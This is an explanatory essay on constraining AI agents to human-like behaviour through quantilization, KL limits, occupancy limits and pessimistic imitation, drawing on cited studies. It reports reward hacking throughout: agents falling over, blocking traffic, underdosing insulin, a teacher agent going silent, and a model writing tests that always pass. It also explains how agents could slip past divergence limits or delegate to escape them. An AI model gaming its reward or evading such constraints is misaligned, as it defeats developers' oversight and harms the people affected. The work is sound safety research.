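Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if an action can have hidden benefits of up to B, the guaranteed performance falls by (1/q − 1) · B, or 99B when q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

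Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed reward. In one, a robot had to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. An agent trained only on this reward leaned over and fell. Carey trained the quantilizers by cloning the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. They came closer to the real goal than the reward-trained agents in all three environments.

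Quantilizers compared less favourably with ordinary imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped substantially better than an agent trained to imitate all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Most of the protection in these tests seems to have come from the human demonstrations themselves, and selecting among them improved performance only at hopping. The pinball result is a little surprising because the theoretical guarantee applied only in that environment.

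### Single steps and whole plans

The guarantee covers a single choice, but a computer task involves many. If an agent makes 50 separate choices with q = 0.01, and people take the harmful action in one choice out of 10,000, each choice can add as much as 1 percentage point to the risk. The upper bound on the risk of harm over the whole task is then 50%, compared with a risk of about 0.5% for people.

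Choosing each step separately is even more dangerous when harm comes from repetition. Suppose people delete a file at 1% of steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could delete one at every step, because deletions alone can make up the highest-ranked 1% of human actions. A person who decided independently at each step would have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of deleting 50 files in a row. If the agent instead applies q once, to complete plans, it chooses this sequence with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁸.

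This is the main reason to consider whole plans, but it does not help with every kind of harm. If 0.5% of human plans contain a harmful action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can still choose such plans up to 50% of the time. The bound returns to 1% only if the share of human plans containing a harmful action falls to 1 in 10,000, or if the developer raises q to 0.5, which gives up most of the improvement over human performance.

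An agent also does not know in advance which screens will appear, so its plan has to be a policy for the whole task rather than a fixed list of clicks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents an efficient algorithm for finding such a policy when the environment has finitely many states, but a desktop has far too many states to list. A developer could approximate the method by running a human-like agent 100 times in a copy of the software and keeping the best run. This works only when the copy behaves like the real system and the runs have no outside effects.

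A quantilizer might also avoid its limits by handing the work to another program. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do. That reply may be getting weaker, because about a quarter of the freelancers' workflows in Wang, Shao and colleagues' study already involved AI tools. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build the same limits into agents it creates.

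### What a rare action costs in nats

Developers of language models use a KL penalty more often than quantilization. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. If people take an action with probability p, an agent that always takes it has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from human behaviour. For an action that people take once in 10,000 times, this is about 9.2 nats. The divergence is smaller if the agent takes the action less often, assuming it keeps the relative frequencies of all other actions unchanged.

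| How often the agent takes the action | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 9.2 |

An agent's divergence from human behaviour adds up over the steps of a task. Raising the probability of a sensible action from 50% to 80% adds about 0.19 nats, so doing this at 50 steps adds about 9.6. A limit on total divergence that allows these 50 modest improvements also allows the agent to take one harmful action with certainty.

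If people take a harmful action 0.01% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from human behaviour is at most log(100), or 4.6 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could take the harmful action about 57% of the time, because a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average over actions, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become.

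When the developer sets a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the agent can make any departure from human behaviour that brings enough reward to outweigh the penalty. With β = 0.05, taking the harmful action with certainty is worthwhile if it adds more than about 0.46 to the expected value. At the weight of 0.0001 that Lv and colleagues use, the threshold would be roughly a thousandth of the reward for a completed task.

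A KL limit still has an advantage over limits on some other measures, because it rules out any action that the base policy never takes. Total variation distance, by contrast, depends only on how much probability the agent moves, so a shift towards an action that people never take counts the same as an equal shift towards a common one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that, under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, and these may be exactly the wrong ones if the reward is flawed.

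### When the base policy is a learned imitation

That protection depends on the base policy giving dangerous actions zero or near-zero probability. In practice the base policy is a model trained to predict people, and such a model rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Michael Cohen and colleagues make this their central objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still an excellent model of the person, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats from the person to the imitator. If an agent always takes the action, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is 6.9 nats, which a budget may allow. But the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the person never takes the action. Training an imitator keeps the divergence from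 the person to the imitator small, but it does not limit the divergence from the agent to the person.

More data only slowly increases the penalty for an action that never appears in the recordings. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2). After 10,000 recorded steps without the action, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, which gives a penalty of 9.2 nats. After a million steps, the penalty is 13.8 nats. A hundred times more data therefore adds only 4.6 nats, and it may add nothing in a situation that no recording covers.

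Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. It concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first invoice dated 2027. The argument has five steps:

1. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average over every policy that a computer program can produce. Shorter programs get more weight, and each additional bit of length halves it.
2. For any program that fits the human records, there is another that acts in the same way until E happens and then pursues the highest reward.
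3. Before E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first over the second.
4. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
5. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least this share of its prediction to pursuing the highest reward. The agent can switch to that behaviour for at most Δ · log 2 nats, or about 0.69Δ, and afterwards continue for as long as it likes at no further cost.

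If the extra instructions took 30 bits, the switch would use about 21 nats. A program that recognises the event and searches for a high-reward policy would need many more bits, so the theorem does not show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem matters because the number of nats needed does not rise with the length of the task, and rises with the amount of training data only because new events become harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, since there is always some simple event that has not yet occurred.

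The theorem leads to a safety problem only if the reward differs from what the designers want, near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, and the agent is clever enough to find that behaviour. No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, but Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so developers should not expect better prediction alone to solve the problem.

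### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the agent's base policy. A small separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores.

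Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty, but the agent either learned nothing or found a rewarding strategy and then stopped responding to the penalty. They next built a network whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to do the same. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used almost all of them trying.

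With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce something that the base policy would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose text the policy had learned from.

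Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and picked the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

The experiment supports part of the theory, that an agent can adopt a simple pattern people rarely follow while diverging only slightly from the imitator. But silence is much simpler than a plan to deceive or disable a supervisor, and Mixtral had learned from general text, not from records of trusted teachers. Silence might count as a larger divergence from an imitator trained on carefully chosen demonstrations, though the theorem suggests that some unwanted patterns would still count as small ones.

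### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

Even with a perfect model of a person, an agent can choose nearly the same actions as that person at every step and still end up in a situation the person would never reach. For example, an office agent that postpones difficult emails slightly more often than people do may eventually have a backlog unlike any in the records.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment in which the reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

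They therefore limit the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends in each situation and takes each action there. To compare the agent's shares μ with the base policy's shares μ₀, they use the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where s is a situation and a an action. This measure penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. If the base policy spends 1 in 10,000 of its steps on a certain action in a certain situation, an agent that spends all its time there has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats and a χ² of 9,999.

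The advantage of this approach is a guarantee about the true reward, which the developer cannot measure. Let r be the correlation between the true reward and the reward used in training, measured on the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) · ( G_training − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Each G is the agent's gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the relevant reward. If r = 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation in the training reward, its true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent could be worse than the base policy. The researchers also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

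They tested the idea in simulations where the training reward was known to be flawed. In the traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable reward as long as cars behave like human drivers. But an agent trained on it alone learned to block motorway entrances, so the other cars went faster and those on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
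|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The limit on actions prevented the worst results in all four settings, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations it gave no real improvement over the base policy. The limit on situations helped in all four. These results use the strength of limit that worked best for each method according to the true reward. A developer would not normally know which strength that is, although the χ² limit also worked well over a wider range of strengths.

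For a computer-use agent, the method would require a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's screens and actions from people's. That network could detect an abnormal backlog, but it might also penalise a harmless script because people rarely run one, or proper use of new software because it would look unfamiliar at first. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test office software, so how often this would happen is unknown.

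### Measured effects of KL penalties on reward hacking

A strong enough KL penalty can prevent reward hacking, but it may also prevent the agent from learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader let the model write its own test function and accepted any that ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much reward as a correct solution.

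The table shows the results with the system prompt used in training. Reward hacking means the model gave a wrong solution and a test that always passes.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty under a different prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

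The ordinary penalty eliminated the hacking, but it also eliminated about two thirds of the gain in correct solutions. Across four prompts, the penalised model's accuracy stayed within three points of the starting model's. The size of the loss is uncertain, because accuracy varied by several points between runs, and under one prompt even training without a penalty did not improve accuracy.

The base policy in this experiment was the starting model rather than a person. That model had never written a self-passing test in the evaluation, so staying close to it was safe in this respect. The result suggests that penalising distance from a well-behaved reference can suppress hacking, but it doesn't show that human records are a good reference. If the people in the records had sometimes written empty tests to finish early, the same penalty would have preserved that habit.

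The last row of the table comes from a variation that Zhao and colleagues propose. The model learns to program under one system prompt, and the penalty applies only to its answers without a system prompt. This let the model change how it programs more freely while its usual behaviour stayed the same. The researchers suggest that this made hacking attempts less likely to appear in training, so reinforcement learning had fewer to reward. How much a KL penalty limits learning may therefore depend partly on where the developer applies it.

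Penalties on a chatbot's answers have also helped in other tests. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a flawed model of human preferences, its score from a more reliable model fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty and rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty. In their set-up, a chatbot's answer is a single choice, so limiting its actions is the same as limiting its situations, which is not true for agents that use tools over many steps.

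In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that some developers have nevertheless abandoned the penalty for tasks that a program can check. The penalty slows training and does not always improve results. They suggest a method that does not require staying close to any base policy. They observe that hacked rewards are often fragile. For example, a grading model may give a wrong answer full marks because of its formatting, and a small change to the answer removes the reward. Their method penalises large gradients, which steers training towards behaviour whose reward does not depend on such details.

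In language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues' method worked better than a KL penalty and stopped a small model from exploiting its grader in mathematics problems. But the mathematical argument behind the method does not cover stable errors. A grader that does not test for a bank check would reward every way of skipping the check equally, so the method would have no fragility in the reward to detect.

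### Asking for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and changing the imitator. An ordinary imitator averages the predictions of all plausible accounts of how the person behaves. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

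Suppose three models of a clerk's behaviour remain plausible, and they put the chance that the clerk checks a supplier's bank details at 20%, 70% and 100%. The lowest probability of checking is 20%, and the lowest probability of skipping the check is zero, because in the third model the clerk always checks. The imitator acts on these lowest probabilities, so it would check the details 20% of the time, never skip the check, and ask for help the other 80% of the time.

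If one of the plausible accounts is true, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator must therefore be within 10 nats of the person, which closes the gap that the theorem exposed. Actions that the person would never take have zero probability, so the agent cannot take them.

An agent that asks for help on most steps would be of little use. In the theory, the probability of asking falls over time, and the sum of the cubes of these probabilities over all future steps is finite. If that sum is S, the agent can have a 10% or higher chance of asking on at most 1,000 · S steps, since 0.1³ is 1/1,000. The result does not guarantee that S is small enough for ordinary office work.

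Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator. A developer could train several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but models trained on the same records may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the models cover all the important possibilities. They also accept that the method limits how far an agent can surpass people. It cannot correct bad practice either, because an imitator that predicts with certainty that the clerks skip a check will not raise a question about it.

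### Copying an expert without the expert's skill

All these methods assume that an action safe for a person is about as safe for the agent. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano objects that people and machines have different abilities, so an agent may be unable to match a person exactly, and the closest available imitation may be a bad one.

His example is a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. If the robot always fails, its divergence from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it always succeeds, the divergence is infinite because the person never takes ten seconds, so by this measure the robot imitates the person best when it fails every time.

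A computer-use agent could have a similar problem when a task is safe only for someone who can finish it. Suppose an experienced administrator moves a database by switching off the old server, starting the new one and fixing whatever goes wrong. An agent can switch off the old server just as the administrator does but lack the skill to make the repairs. A limit on action probabilities would not prevent this first action, because the agent and the administrator take it with the same probability. A limit on the situations the agent reaches might respond to the long outage that follows, but only after the agent has caused one in training.

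Christiano offers a partial solution in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person and the AI each try to make their work look like the other's, while a second AI system tries to tell the two apart. The person must still complete the task every time, but does so in a way that the AI can imitate. If this works, they settle on a method that both can carry out. The administrator might copy the database first, test the copy and leave the old server running until the end, even though an expert could safely work faster.

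This method can teach the agent only what it and the person can both do in the same way. As Christiano points out, if one can move only by walking and the other only by crawling, they have no shared way to move. It also takes a lot of human work, because people have to adapt their demonstrations to each agent's weaknesses. Logs of ordinary work, such as those Meta set out to collect, show how experts act when nobody needs to follow what they do.
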